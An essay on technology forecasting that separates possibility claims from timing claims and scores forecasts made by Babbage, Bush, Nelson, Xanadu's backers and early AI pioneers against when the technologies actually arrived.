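# Right about what can be built, wrong about when: the record of anticipated technologies

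## What does it mean to be right about the possibility and wrong about the date?

Technology forecasters try to predict what machines people will be able to build and when they will have them. Many have been right about the machine but wrong about the date. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in the 1830s, about a century before anyone had a working one. Several founders of artificial intelligence (AI) expected certain machines to be built within ten or twenty years, but those machines took far longer. Other forecasters made the opposite mistake and said machines were far off or impossible shortly before they were built.

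These cases bear on whether a good argument that a machine is possible gives any support to the date predicted with it. People now ask this about advanced AI. Answering it requires separating the forecasters' claims, because they often put several into one sentence.

### Claims and arguments

A *possibility claim* is an undated claim that people can build a machine of a stated kind. A *timing claim* is a claim about when such a machine will exist or be in use, given as a single year, a range of years or a probability by a certain year. A third kind of claim is that someone will build the machine. This is stronger than a possibility claim, because someone must also want the machine, pay for it and be free to make it, but it need not include a date.

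In *Libraries of the Future* (1965), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider distinguished between "can" and "will". He had no doubt that great advances in handling recorded knowledge were achievable before 2000, but wrote that whether people would make them "depends strongly on how societies and nations set their goals". He also estimated that if the largest fast computer memories kept doubling in size every two years, one of them could hold all the solid literature of a scientific subfield in 1985. A reader could accept the claim about what was achievable and reject the other two without contradiction.

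The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke gave a pure example of the third claim when he wrote of two technical developments, "They're both going to happen, but nobody knows when." This is a stronger claim than saying they are possible, but because it gives no date, no amount of waiting can prove it wrong.

A *conceptual argument* is one made from known laws, logic, design or existing examples before the machine exists. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) reproduces an example about spaceflight from Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology. Early in the twentieth century, engineers understood the physics of rocket propulsion well and could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminium structure with reasonable accuracy. They concluded that a multistage chemical rocket could reach orbit, although they lacked the metalworking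 and engineering experience to build one. Their calculation was sound, but they could not use it to work out the year in which industry would acquire those skills.

Drexler calls this kind of reasoning *exploratory engineering*. In a passage that Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes, he describes its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law", as opposed to "the time-bound consequences of human actions". Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* makes the case for molecular nanotechnology, which means manufacturing with machines the size of molecules, partly by pointing out that trees already contain molecular machinery. It adds that people could have conceived and analysed the technology, though not built it, using scientific knowledge that was already forty years old. If so, the argument had been available for four decades while nobody could build the technology,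 so its availability was a poor guide to how soon anyone would.

Econ Analysis Tools' *Arthur C. Clarke and future technology* (2024) quotes a 1962 essay in which Clarke also gave a rule of thumb about possibility claims. According to the rule, an eminent elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call it impossible. The rule doesn't cover dates. Logic gives it some support, because a possibility claim can be proved by one working machine but not refuted by any number of missed dates.

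### The four stages

A technology arrives in stages, so the question "When will it arrive?" has more than one answer. The first stage is the *idea*, a description of the machine and what it would do. A *working demonstration* is a machine that does the thing at least once, under whatever conditions its makers need. A *practical product* does it reliably and cheaply enough for someone other than the makers to want it. A technology is in *widespread use* when a large part of the population that could use it does so. Decades may separate one stage from the next.

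Steam transport took longer to arrive than an early prediction suggested. Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, recalls that the physician and poet Erasmus Darwin predicted in a 1791 poem that steam would "soon" drag the barge and drive the "rapid car". Richard Trevithick developed the first steam locomotive in 1802. By the time George Stephenson began assembling his own engine at a colliery in 1814, most people had dismissed the technology as neat but not really practical, and the railways came only later.

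If a forecaster in 1791 had promised "steam carriages within fifteen years", whether the date was right would depend on what the promise meant. Trevithick gave a working demonstration with four years to spare, but the date was much too early for ordinary travellers to be going by steam.

The obstacle to a technology may also change from stage to stage. Engineers had worked out MP3 compression, which shrinks music files enough to send them over a network, well before anyone had a settled way to sell music with it. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) lists licences, payment systems, a place to buy the files and record companies with a reason to cooperate as the missing pieces. Streaming services put these together over the following two decades. An engineer could have known everything about compression and still have had no basis for predicting when that would happen. The same goes for searching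 text by computer. Lesk's *The Seven Ages of Information Retrieval* places the research in the 1950s and early 1960s, a struggle for adoption in the 1970s and routine use in the 1980s and 1990s.

Few forecasters estimate the time for each stage separately. Licklider did so in an earlier essay, *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, about people and computers thinking together in close partnership. He adopted a study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, and reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. He gave a wide range for the second figure in the next sentence, "The 15 may be 10 or 500", which is reproduced on AZ Quotes.

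### Measuring a timing error

There are two ways to measure how wrong a date was. Both use the *predicted wait*, the number of years from the forecast to the predicted date, and the *actual wait*, the number of years from the forecast to the event.

- signed difference = actual wait − predicted wait
- ratio = actual wait ÷ predicted wait

Suppose an inventor in 1900 promises a machine in 5 years, and the machine first works in 1960. The machine is 55 years late, and the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait is 60 ÷ 5 = 12.

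The difference between the predicted and actual dates measures how much longer than expected people who planned around the prediction had to wait. The ratio of the actual time to the predicted time relates the error to the length of the forecast. If an inventor promises a machine in 5 years and it arrives 10 years late, the ratio is 3. If the inventor had promised it in 50 years, the same delay would give a ratio of 1.2, which is respectable for such a long forecast. Both numbers are needed, because a ratio of 3 could mean that a job expected to take one year took three or that one expected to take twenty took sixty.

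If a machine arrives late, the predicted date was too early, so the difference is positive and the ratio is above 1. A machine that arrives before its predicted date has a negative difference and a ratio below 1, because the date was too late. If the inventor had promised the machine in 60 years and finished it in 5, the difference would be −55 and the ratio 1/12. The ordinary mean of 12 and 1/12 is about 6, which suggests a habit of promising too soon, even though the two errors are equal in proportion and opposite in direction. The geometric mean, the square root of the two ratios multiplied together, is 1, which correctly shows that the errors cancel out. If the machine has still not arrived, both the difference and the ratio are only minimums, and they grow every year.

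Forecasters are sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but lists wireless telephony and computers among the technologies that did better than people expected, sometimes including their own promoters. ArtsJournal, summarising a New York Times article, says that computers that outplay chess grandmasters came sooner than expected, while flying cars have been slow to arrive.

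Chess computers came earlier than generally expected but decades later than Herbert Simon predicted. In a talk in the 1950s, Simon, one of the founders of AI, said a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, as Open Philanthropy noted in a 2016 study of early AI forecasts. Whether a technology is early or late therefore depends on which forecast it is compared with.

### Vague words and how to score them

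Such arithmetic needs a date for the event, and the wording of a forecast often leaves that date open. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* cites a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be "in use between 1971 and 1991". If wide access means thousands of people, the growth of computer networks made this true in one decade. If it means millions or billions, it came true in a later decade. Another 1964 forecast put "reliable" weather forecasts in use between 1972 and 1988 but gave no figure for reliability. By contrast, anyone with the measurements can check a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

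Readers can score a vague prediction as a hit or a miss, depending on how generously they read it. Generous readers usually say that "something like it" exists. Darwin's verse of 1791 also promised a flying chariot borne on steam. Aircraft came more than a century later, but almost none of them flew on steam, so readers can disagree about whether they count. "Soon" leaves the date similarly open, as does "visible future", Simon's phrase for when machines would handle the full range of problems that human minds handle. The choice of reading can change the verdict on a forecaster's whole record. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, gave the futurist Ray Kurzweil 7% accuracy on a strict reading, while Holden Karnofsky had rated him between "fine" and "mediocre". *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* discusses this dispute.

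Licklider's forecast shows that even a careful author can be judged right or decades late, depending on how strictly he is read. He thought it possible in ten years, and probable within twenty, that people could command machines to "mull over" a subfield of knowledge and organise it for them, provided somebody first defined "mulling". His report went to its sponsor in January 1964, so the probable date is 1984. On a generous reading he was right, because text search was entering routine use by then. But he also said such a system should produce suggestions, answers to questions and summaries made to order, like those of a good human assistant. A strict reader might say that this arrived only with the chatbots of late 2022, 38 years late. On that reading, the wait was 58 years against a predicted 20, a ratio of 2.9.

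The scoring rule for the cases that follow tries to keep this freedom within bounds.

1. Use the forecaster's own words and own date. A claim without a date gets no timing score.
2. Decide from the words which of the four stages the forecaster meant. Where they fit more than one, give the actual wait to each.
3. Count the machine as having arrived when it has every feature that the forecaster named. If it has only some of them, call it a partial match and name what is missing.
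4. Call a date a hit or a miss only if every reasonable reading leads to the same verdict. Otherwise the verdict is "undecided", with the wait on each reading.
5. Treat "within ten years" as a claim about the tenth year, and any earlier arrival as a hit. For a range, measure the error from the nearer end.

The possibility claim is judged separately from the date, and it counts as true once the first working demonstration fits the description. Rule 4 follows Open Philanthropy's observation that even a loosely worded forecast can be plainly true or false if all reasonable interpretations agree. Licklider's "mulling" forecast is undecided under that rule.

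Open Philanthropy found that long-range forecasters seldom state how confident they are, and when they do, they use words such as "possibly" and "likely". No scoring rule can make up for this missing information. A forecaster who gives a date a 30% chance should expect to miss it more often than not, so a miss counts less against them than against someone who was certain.

### Amara's law

Writers on this subject often quote Amara's law, the saying that people expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. Roy Amara was an engineer and for many years president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation. Boing Boing's obituary, *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), attributes the standard wording to him. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates it to 1978 but names no publication. Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984, told Ridley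 that Amara had stated the idea long before they met, and that the first instance is probably in a report from the 1960s or 1970s.

The earliest version that can be traced to print is in Licklider's 1965 book, where he wrote in a footnote on page 17 that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. He called this "a modern maxim", so it was already in circulation, and Saffo believes that vaguer forms go back to the early 1900s.

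The news in that footnote fits the maxim badly, because the growth Licklider assumed was too slow over the short run. He had just learned that computer makers were announcing new memories for delivery in 1966, with up to 72 million bits per computer. That was about seven times the largest fast memory in his main text, an increase that should have taken nearly six years at his assumed rate of doubling.

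The saying is a maxim, not a finding, and Saffo reports that Amara regarded it as an observation, useful as a rule of thumb. Digitopoly offers reasons why it might hold. In the short run, technologists overlook the purchasing rules, compatibility checks, training and settled routines that a product must get past inside any organisation. In the long run, they cannot foresee what thousands of firms and users, experimenting separately, will do with it. These explanations are plausible, but they are supported only by examples such as digital music and the commercial internet, all of which eventually succeeded. A technology that never stopped disappointing people would be left out, so the examples cannot show how often the second half of the saying comes true.

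The saying is also about *effects*, which puts it mostly in the last of the four stages. It contains no forecast of whether or when anyone will get a machine to work. People who use it also disagree about how long the short run lasts. Licklider's version compares one year with five or ten, and Bill Gates's 1996 version, recorded in WIST (2023), compares two with ten. Ridley thinks expectations are too high for the first ten years, too low over twenty and, by his own estimate, about right at fifteen. With limits that flexible, the saying fits almost any history of a successful technology. People sometimes credit it to Clarke, but in 1951 he contradicted half of it when he wrote that the most daring prophecies come to look "laughably conservative" in the long run, and often in the short run too.

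## Why was Babbage's general-purpose computer not built for a century?

Charles Babbage (1791–1871) was an English mathematician who designed two kinds of calculating machine but completed neither. The Difference Engine, which he began in the early 1820s, was meant only to make mathematical tables. The Analytical Engine, which he conceived in 1834, was meant to carry out any calculation that someone could write as a series of arithmetical steps.

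The Difference Engine calculated tables using only addition. *The Little Engines that Could've* (Collier, 1970) illustrates the method with one of Babbage's favourite formulas, x² + x + 41. For x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 it gives 41, 43, 47 and 53. The gaps between these values are 2, 4 and 6, growing by 2 each time, so a machine that starts with 41, 2 and 2 can produce the whole table by adding. By June 1822 Babbage had a small model that calculated thirty values of this formula in two and a half minutes.

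### How the Analytical Engine was meant to work

Babbage's memoir, *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* (1864), described an engine with two main parts. The *store*, like a modern computer's memory, would hold numbers on a thousand columns of fifty toothed wheels, one wheel for each digit. The *mill*, like a processor, would do arithmetic on them. Punched cards would control the machine, an idea Babbage took from the Jacquard loom, in which the holes in a string of cards fix the pattern of the cloth. *Operation cards* would set the mill to add, subtract, multiply or divide. *Variable cards* would select the two columns that supplied the numbers and the column that received the result.

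Suppose an operator wants (ab + c) × d and has put a, b, c and d in columns 1 to 4. The cards would make the engine do the following:

1. multiply column 1 by column 2 and put the product in column 5
2. add column 3 to column 5 and put the sum in column 6
3. multiply column 6 by column 4 and put the answer in column 7

This takes three operation cards and nine variable cards. The same cards work for any values of a, b, c and d, so Babbage expected the engine to acquire a library of them.

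Many calculations can't follow a fixed list of steps, because the next step depends on a result not yet known. The Italian scientist Mossotti raised this difficulty in 1840, when Babbage explained the engine to a group in Turin. Babbage had a mechanical solution. If a column holds 423 and the mill subtracts 511, the wheels can't show a negative number, so they turn to a row of nines followed by 12. The borrowing runs past the topmost wheel and moves an arm. That arm could turn the cards on to the next set, or wind them back so that the engine repeated a step. Programmers now call these operations branching and looping.

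Punched cards made the design general. Babbage argued that any formula is a combination of the four operations, and that the string of cards could be as long as anyone liked. The engine's size limited how fast it could calculate, but not what it could calculate. It could multiply numbers k times longer than its columns by splitting them up, which took k² times as long. When the store was full, it could punch numbers onto cards and read them back later.

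### What Lovelace's Notes added

Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, published an account of the Turin meetings in 1842. Ada Lovelace translated it into English the next year and added notes about three times as long as the original. *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage* begins with Menabrea's division of mathematical work into a mechanical part, which follows fixed laws, and a part that needs reasoning. Lovelace went further in her notes. *Lovelace and Babbage and the creation of the 1843 notes* quotes her as writing that the engine could combine "general symbols" in sequences of unlimited variety, and so did not belong with "mere 'calculating machines'". The University of Oklahoma credits her with explaining that the engine would be a programmable computer, with operations equivalent to branching and looping.

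Ada Lovelace's ideas are hard to separate from Babbage's. He recalled suggesting several of the examples, but said that she chose which to use and did the algebra herself, except for the calculation of the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in many branches of mathematics. He said he did that one to save her the trouble, and she sent it back after finding "a grave mistake".

Babbage considered the two texts together "a complete demonstration" that machinery could now perform all the operations of mathematical analysis. The claim that this was possible was in print by 1843, along with a conceptual argument for it.

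### Was Victorian engineering too crude?

A common explanation for the delay is that workshops of the time could not cut metal precisely enough. The evidence comes mostly from the Difference Engine. The British government paid for the first one, and Babbage hired the engineer Joseph Clement to make it. Clement had completed about 12,000 of its 25,000 parts when work stopped in 1833. Swade reports in *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer* that later measurements showed Clement could repeat a part to within 1.5 to 2 thousandths of an inch. A section of about 2,000 parts that he assembled in 1832 still works.

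Doron Swade, a curator at the Science Museum in London, led a more ambitious test. Between 1985 and 1991 his team built the calculating section of Difference Engine No. 2, a simpler machine Babbage had designed in 1847–1849. They used modern manufacturing methods but kept to a precision Babbage could have obtained. The assembled engine jammed repeatedly for months, but on 29 November 1991 it completed its first full calculation, a table of powers of seven. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* concludes from the project that precision did not limit Babbage, and that politics, economics and personalities mattered as much as technology.

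The team also had to correct the design. The carrying mechanism could not work as Babbage had drawn it, and he had left out a way to lock the wheels after an operator had set them. Neither fault affected the principle of the machine, but a Victorian builder would have had to find both, probably after paying for the parts.

The result is strong evidence about difference engines but much weaker evidence about the Analytical Engine. A store of a thousand columns with fifty wheels each needs 50,000 wheels, over six times the total number of parts in Difference Engine No. 2, including its printer. Robinson (2026), in *Framework of The Analytical Engine*, calls the smaller machine "vastly simpler". Its main axes need support in only three places, whereas the larger engine's axes need supporting plates at many levels, which make it much harder to assemble and repair. Precision good enough for 8,000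 parts might leave too much friction and wear in a machine many times larger, and nobody has built one to test this.

### An unfinished design

A builder in 1850 would have faced a more basic difficulty, because Babbage had no finished plans. He kept revising the engine from 1834 until his death and made more than thirty sets of drawings. In 1878 the British Association for the Advancement of Science asked a committee, whose members included the mathematicians Cayley and Clifford, whether to have the engine built. In its report, which Ptak (2019) reproduces from *Nature*, the committee praised the design as a marvel of ingenuity but called it "not more than a theoretical possibility" in its present state, meaning that the members could not be certain the machine would run smoothly and do its work. They thought much detail still had to be settled, and perhaps something further invented, and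 they advised against construction.

Researchers who have studied Babbage's papers since then largely support the committee on this point. Plan 28 (2016), a project that aims to build the engine, reported that it was unclear whether any phase of the design was complete and that the mechanisms for control and sequencing were still poorly understood. Swade (2018) found the state of the papers "bleak" for anyone hoping for a definitive design, though Babbage had called one version, Plan 13, the most complete he had ever made. Robinson's later work is more encouraging about the parts that handle numbers, which Babbage drew in great detail. It also confirms that he never specified most of the frame or the many levers connecting the cards to the machinery, though he gave examples and showed in principle that solutions existed.

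### Money, the quarrel and demand

The first Difference Engine had cost £17,470 by Clement's last payment in 1834, enough to buy 22 steam locomotives at the 1831 price of the *John Bull*. Work had stopped in 1833, when Babbage and Clement quarrelled over payment for moving the workshop. The government formally withdrew in 1842, after the Astronomer Royal had called the machine "worthless". Babbage's son Henry thought this a waste, and maintained in *The Analytical Engine* (1910) that about £500 would have completed the calculating part when the government withdrew. Henry was not a neutral judge, but Clement had already made nearly half the parts.

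The first Difference Engine remained unfinished because of the quarrel. Babbage conceived the Analytical Engine only afterwards, so the quarrel can't directly explain why it wasn't built, but it did make a second government grant very unlikely. When he offered the government the plans of Difference Engine No. 2 in 1852, he got no encouragement.

Babbage could have paid for more of the work himself. His father had left him about £100,000 in 1827, and the 1878 committee estimated that the Analytical Engine would cost at least £10,000, and possibly three or four times that. His original fortune could have covered this, but it was a lot to risk on a machine that might not run. He did spend heavily on drawings and experiments, and during the railway boom he had to pay his chief assistant a guinea a day to stop a rival employer from hiring him away.

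Demand for the Analytical Engine is harder to judge. Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son who had read about Babbage's work, finished a wooden-framed difference engine in 1843 using simple hand tools and a primitive lathe. They built two more, and the Computer History Museum records that the British government used the third to produce life insurance tables. These engines are good evidence that a cruder difference engine than Babbage's could be built and had at least a few customers. But they had no store, mill or branching, so they don't show whether anyone could have built the Analytical Engine or would have bought it.

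The committee of 1878 had no doubt that a working Analytical Engine would be useful. But they thought public and private offices needed a better multiplying machine, and they suggested cutting the design down to make one. Customers wanted cheaper arithmetic, which they could get without paying for a general-purpose machine. Collier notes that desk calculators were a widespread commercial success by the beginning of the twentieth century, and that Babbage's work lay entirely outside the line of invention that produced them.

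### Electrical switching and the later builders

Electrical switching would have helped most with the part of the engine that Babbage left undrawn. In his design, levers and rods carried every control signal, and each needed space and support. A relay, a switch worked by an electromagnet, can receive the same signal along a wire. Telegraph engineers were using relays in Babbage's lifetime, long before anyone calculated with them. Relays made a general-purpose computer much easier to build, but their absence does not prove that a mechanical one was impossible. The German engineer Konrad Zuse built a programmable mechanical calculator, the Z1, in 1938, although it was unreliable.

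Several people took up Babbage's problem before the 1940s. Percy Ludgate, an Irish clerk, published a design for an analytical machine in 1909. He later wrote that he did not need to prove such a machine possible because Babbage and Lovelace had already done so. The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo proposed an electromechanical version in 1914. Neither man built a full general-purpose machine. Konrad Zuse completed the Z3, which used telephone relays, in 1941, and Howard Aiken's Harvard Mark I followed in 1944.

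Both machines followed a sequence of instructions automatically, but at first neither could choose between two courses based on a result, the ability Mossotti had asked about. They are therefore partial matches under the scoring rule. The electronic ENIAC, running in the United States by the end of 1945, could make such choices. Babbage had his idea in 1834, so the wait was 107 years for the Z3 and 111 for ENIAC.

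Collier concludes that Babbage was not "influential upon what followed him", which is probably right about the engineering. Little about the Analytical Engine had appeared in print, and historians had still not examined most of the manuscripts in 1970, so later builders could not have copied its mechanisms. Collier's conclusion is less true of the idea. Zuse worked without knowing of Babbage, but Aiken admired Babbage and quoted him at the front of the Mark I's manual. Rathbone, who compiled extracts from Babbage's writings, quotes a brochure for the Ferranti Mark I, an early commercial computer, which credits Babbage with first suggesting such a machine.

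### Was Babbage wrong about the date?

Babbage's own statements about time are narrower than the common description of him as a century ahead of his time, which suggests that he expected computers a century too soon. In November 1822 he recalled feeling confident that a table-making machine was possible and "would not be attended with any extraordinary difficulty". He badly underestimated the difficulty, but he gave no date for the machine in that statement.

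Babbage's 1864 memoir made two claims that can be checked. One was "If I survive some few years longer, the Analytical Engine will exist." He lived another seven years and left only a small, incomplete part of the mill, so the prediction was wrong on any reasonable reading. If "some few years" means seven, the Z3, which came 77 years after the memoir, took 11 times as long as he predicted. If it means fewer, the ratio is even higher. The Analytical Engine itself has still not been built.

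A few lines later Babbage considered what would happen if he failed. He thought "half a century may probably elapse" before anyone without his papers attempted so unpromising a task, which points to 1914. Ludgate published his design 45 years after the memoir, and Zuse began building the Z1 in 1936, 72 years after it. The forecast was slightly too long if a design on paper counts as an attempt, and much too short if it doesn't, so the formal verdict is "undecided". It was still a far better estimate than the one he gave for himself. In his 1888 paper, also called *The Analytical Engine*, Henry Babbage was "well assured that a time will come" when such an engine would be completed, but he gave no date.

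## How far did Bush and Nelson foresee the web?

The World Wide Web is a collection of documents on many separately owned computers, joined by links that a reader can follow. Tim Berners-Lee, a British programmer at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, proposed it in 1989 and announced it publicly in 1991. Two Americans had described much of what it does decades earlier. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had directed American scientific research for the war, published a design for a desk that would store and link documents. In the 1960s Ted Nelson, who was teaching sociology at Vassar College, coined the word *hypertext* for linked writing. He then spent decades trying to build a worldwide hypertext system called Xanadu.

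### Bush's Memex

In *As We May Think*, Bush (1945) wrote that Babbage's idea was sound but failed because the machine was too expensive to build and maintain in his day. By 1945 factories could make complicated devices cheaply and reliably, and Bush wrote that "something is bound to come of it".

Bush hoped for a machine he called the Memex, a desk with two slanting screens, a keyboard, and a set of buttons and levers. Microfilm inside would hold the owner's books, records and letters, shrunk so far that a million volumes would fit into one end of the desk. The owner would buy most of this material on film and photograph the rest on a copying plate. Typing a book's code would bring its title page onto a screen.

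Bush's main complaint was about indexes. A library files each item in one place, and a searcher has to work down to it from class to subclass, then come out and start again for the next item. People remember by association, so he wanted the machine to let its owner join any two items directly:

1. The owner brings up one item on each screen.
2. At the press of a key, the machine marks each item with a pattern of dots that stands for the other's number.
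3. Whenever either item is on a screen, the owner can press a button to call up the other.

Bush called a series of items joined in this way a *trail*. The links ran both ways, which is easy to arrange when one machine holds both documents.

Bush's Memex had no network, so its owners could share work only by passing on copies. Bush imagined an owner who builds a trail of linked documents about why the short Turkish bow beat the English longbow in the Crusades. Years later he photographs the whole trail and gives the film to a friend, who puts it into his own Memex. If the friend then improved the trail, the first owner would not see the change. Bush also expected encyclopaedias to be sold with trails already in them, and some people to make trails for a living. Barnet (2008), in *The Technical Evolution of Vannevar Bush's Memex*, stresses that the machine was a private device in every version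 of Bush's essay. H. G. Wells had come closer to a shared store in 1938, when he proposed a "planetary memory for all mankind", also on microfilm, and saw "no practical obstacle whatever now" to indexing it.

Bush's own laboratory had already had trouble building microfilm machines. In 1937 he began a code-breaking machine for the US Navy that was meant to use microfilm, but the film tore easily and was sensitive to heat and light. His team switched to paper tape, and the machine still failed to start when the Navy unpacked it. His next project, the Rapid Selector, was supposed to run film past a photocell at six feet per second and check 60,000 items a minute, but the film warped at that speed. The team didn't have a working machine until late 1943, and it was so unreliable that the Navy put it straight into storage. The Memex design borrowed the Selector's main parts. The approach wasn't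 new either, since Emanuel Goldberg had patented a microfilm retrieval machine in 1931. Bush seems not to have known about it, according to micro-histories.ch's *Memory expanded*.

### How near did Bush think it was?

When Bush described the Memex in 1945, he didn't say when it would be built, so the prediction gets no timing score. He called it "a future device for individual use" and thought most of it conventional, apart from some "projection forward of present-day mechanisms and gadgetry". That suggests he thought it was fairly near, but the description was too vague for a reader to plan around.

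In his later writings, Bush described the Memex as closer but never gave a date for it. In "Memex II" (1959), which Barnet quotes, he wrote that steps that had been "merely dreams" were "coming into the realm of practicality", and that it was time to try again. By then he wanted to store the records in organic crystals. "Memex Revisited" (1967) predicted that libraries would mechanise first, then groups of specialists would share machines, and personal machines would come last, held back mainly by their cost. He also expected the machine to learn its owner's habits and build new trails while the owner was away. In his 1970 memoir he admitted that nobody could have built a Memex when the first essay appeared, but thought the day had "come far closer".

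Bush was right that the memex was coming closer, but he was following the wrong technology. Digital computers had disk storage by 1957, yet he distrusted digital electronics as a way to keep records. He wrote in his memoir that he could not have caught up with the new techniques and did not want to look foolish trying.

It isn't clear when the Memex arrived, or whether it has. Apple's HyperCard, a program for making linked notes on a personal computer, came out in 1987, 42 years after Bush's essay. It had the Memex's privacy and links but came with no library. Gray (1999) thought in *What Next?* that engineers were still only "on the verge of realizing" the Memex after 54 years, by which time the web was already in wide use.

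### Nelson adds the network

In *A File Structure for the Complex, the Changing and the Indeterminate* (1965), Nelson described a computer file for writers and scientists that would be "much like the personal side of Bush's Memex". Writers keep several drafts, move passages about and put off decisions, and the business files of the time did not allow for this. Nelson proposed the *zippered list*, which let the user join entries in one list to entries in another, such as the headings of an outline to the passages of a draft, and then rearrange either list without losing the connections. He used "hypertext" for written or pictorial material connected in too complex a way to present conveniently on paper. Like Bush, he also made an argument about cost. The University of Waterloo's *Xanadu and the Web*, a lecture page on the paper, highlights his remark that computing had already become considerably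 cheaper.

By 1972 Nelson had added what the Memex lacked. He now divided Bush's idea into a personal console, a digital network to deliver full texts to it, and new documents written as hypertext. Xanadu was to turn this into a single worldwide library with four guarantees:

- *Two-way links.* A reader of any passage can see what other people have linked to it.
- *Permanent versions.* The system keeps every earlier state of a document.
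- *Quotation by reference.* A quoting document contains a pointer to the passage instead of a copy, and the system fetches the words from the original. Nelson calls this *transclusion*.
- *Payment.* Each use of a passage earns its author a small royalty, even when someone else has quoted it.

These guarantees depend on each other. The system can pay a quoted author only if the quotation still points to its source, and the pointer works only if nobody can delete the source. This made it hard to release a simpler version first and add the rest later.

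### Engelbart's working demonstration

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, told Barnet that Bush had inspired him with the idea of people and machines changing together. On 9 December 1968 he demonstrated a computer system called NLS to an audience in San Francisco. He edited text on a screen, used a mouse to follow links between passages, and worked on a document with a colleague about 30 miles away.

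In 1968, 23 years after Bush's essay and three years after Nelson's paper, Engelbart demonstrated a working hypertext system, showing that it could be built. The demonstration left open how to build the web, because one laboratory ran the computer that held all the documents. Engelbart did not have to link documents belonging to strangers who might move them, delete them or use incompatible machines.

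### The dates for Xanadu

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), his book arguing for nanotechnology, Drexler forecast a global hypertext system, using Xanadu as his example. Hypertext programs already existed, so his forecast concerned the system's scale and effects. He expected it to improve public debate because anyone reading a claim could also find the criticisms others had attached to it. A worldwide system was running about five years later, but it lacked the two-way links this benefit requires. A critic can link to an article on the web, but the article's readers will not see the link unless the publisher chooses to show it.

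John Walker, a founder of the software company Autodesk, gave the clearest dates. Autodesk agreed to buy 80% of Xanadu in April 1988, and at the press conference Walker (1988) said Xanadu would be a product by 1989 and that "by 1995 it will begin to change the world". He expected the first system to be on the market within 18 months, by October 1989. He warned that the complete design would be "difficult, protracted, and expensive" to build, and promised only a small system at first. To show how much could happen in five years, he pointed to Autodesk's sales, which had grown from $17,000 in 1982 to more than $79 million in 1987. Those sales were evidence that Autodesk could sell finished software, but they were little help in estimating how long Xanadu's programmers would need to finish theirs.

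Two weeks after the 18 months ran out, someone on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, reported hearing Nelson hint that Xanadu was almost ready. Bassett (1989), in *Xanadu*, replied that Nelson had been saying so for ten years. He suspected that with Autodesk in charge it might take less than another ten, but even that was too hopeful. In December 1990 the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported a new goal of "sometime next year". An Autodesk executive joked that the company would then ask *Guinness* to recognize Xanadu as the longest software project in history. Autodesk gave up Xanadu in 1992 without having sold it. In 2014 Nelson's group released a demonstration that showed quotations beside their sources, which partly matched what he had foreseen.

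Walker's product date was therefore wrong on any reasonable reading. He predicted a wait of a year and a half, and it has now passed 38 years, more than 25 times as long. His 1995 date was also wrong, because the "it" in his sentence refers to Xanadu. If he had said "hypertext", it would have been one of the best forecasts in the field. Online shops and commercial web browsers were spreading quickly in 1995, but they used the web rather than Xanadu.

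### What Berners-Lee left out

People typically stayed at CERN for two years, and much of what they knew about its equipment and software was lost when they left. *Information Management* (Berners-Lee, 1989) proposed linking the whole laboratory's records to solve this problem. In 1980 Berners-Lee had written a small program called Enquire to link his own notes, without realising that there was already a word for such systems. His manager, Mike Sendall, wrote "Vague but exciting" on the 1989 proposal, which CERN has kept.

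The design became simpler in several steps.

1. *No central control.* CERN's groups used incompatible computers and already had their own records. Any group had to be able to join its system to the others without permission or coordination.
2. *Separate programs for storing and showing.* One computer would hold the documents and the reader's computer would display them, with a fixed standard for messages between the two. Programmers could then write either part for any kind of machine.
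3. *Old data first.* A *gateway* program would present existing records, such as the telephone book, as if they were hypertext. New users would find something useful on the first day.
4. *No payment or copyright system.* Berners-Lee listed these under "non requirements", because CERN cared more about exchanging information than about protecting it.
5. *One-way links.* The proposal did not discuss this choice, and even asked for private links "to and from" public information. In the system he built in 1990, however, a link was just the address of another document, written into the page that cited it.

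Suppose a physicist at CERN wants to cite a page kept at Stanford. With two-way links, Stanford's computer must record the citation, show it to readers, and notify CERN's computer if the page moves. Every pair of sites would need compatible records and cooperative staff, or a central registry that they all trusted. With a one-way link, the physicist types the address and nobody at Stanford has to do anything, but the link stops working if Stanford deletes the page.

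| | Memex (1945 design) | Xanadu (design) | Web (1991) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of documents | Film in each owner's desk | One worldwide library | Any owner's computer |
| Direction of links | Both ways | Both ways | One way |
| Old versions | Stay on the film | Permanent | Owner may delete them |
| Quotation | Photographed copy | Fetched from the original | Ordinary copy |
| Payment | Owner buys the film | Royalty for each use | None built in |

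The web could spread more easily without the guarantees because each newcomer could join alone. Berners-Lee wanted the information to grow past a "critical threshold", after which its usefulness would draw in more users, who would add more information. Requiring sites to agree with each other would have slowed that growth at the start, when site owners had least to gain from joining.

This explanation is persuasive but hard to test. Xanadu never reached the market, so nobody knows whether users would have accepted its rules. Price may have mattered as much as design in the web's competition with Gopher, a rival system that also had no two-way links. CERN let anyone use the web's software without charge from April 1993, soon after the University of Minnesota had announced fees for some Gopher users. The comparison with Xanadu is better evidence of how hard each design was to build. Berners-Lee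 wrote his first working version in a few months, while a funded team worked for four years on a system with all the guarantees and failed to finish it.

### Function, mechanism and date

Nelson came closer than Bush to foreseeing the web's function. Bush described a private library whose owner could follow and share trails, while Nelson described people all over the world publishing linked documents to each other over a digital network, as they now do on the web.

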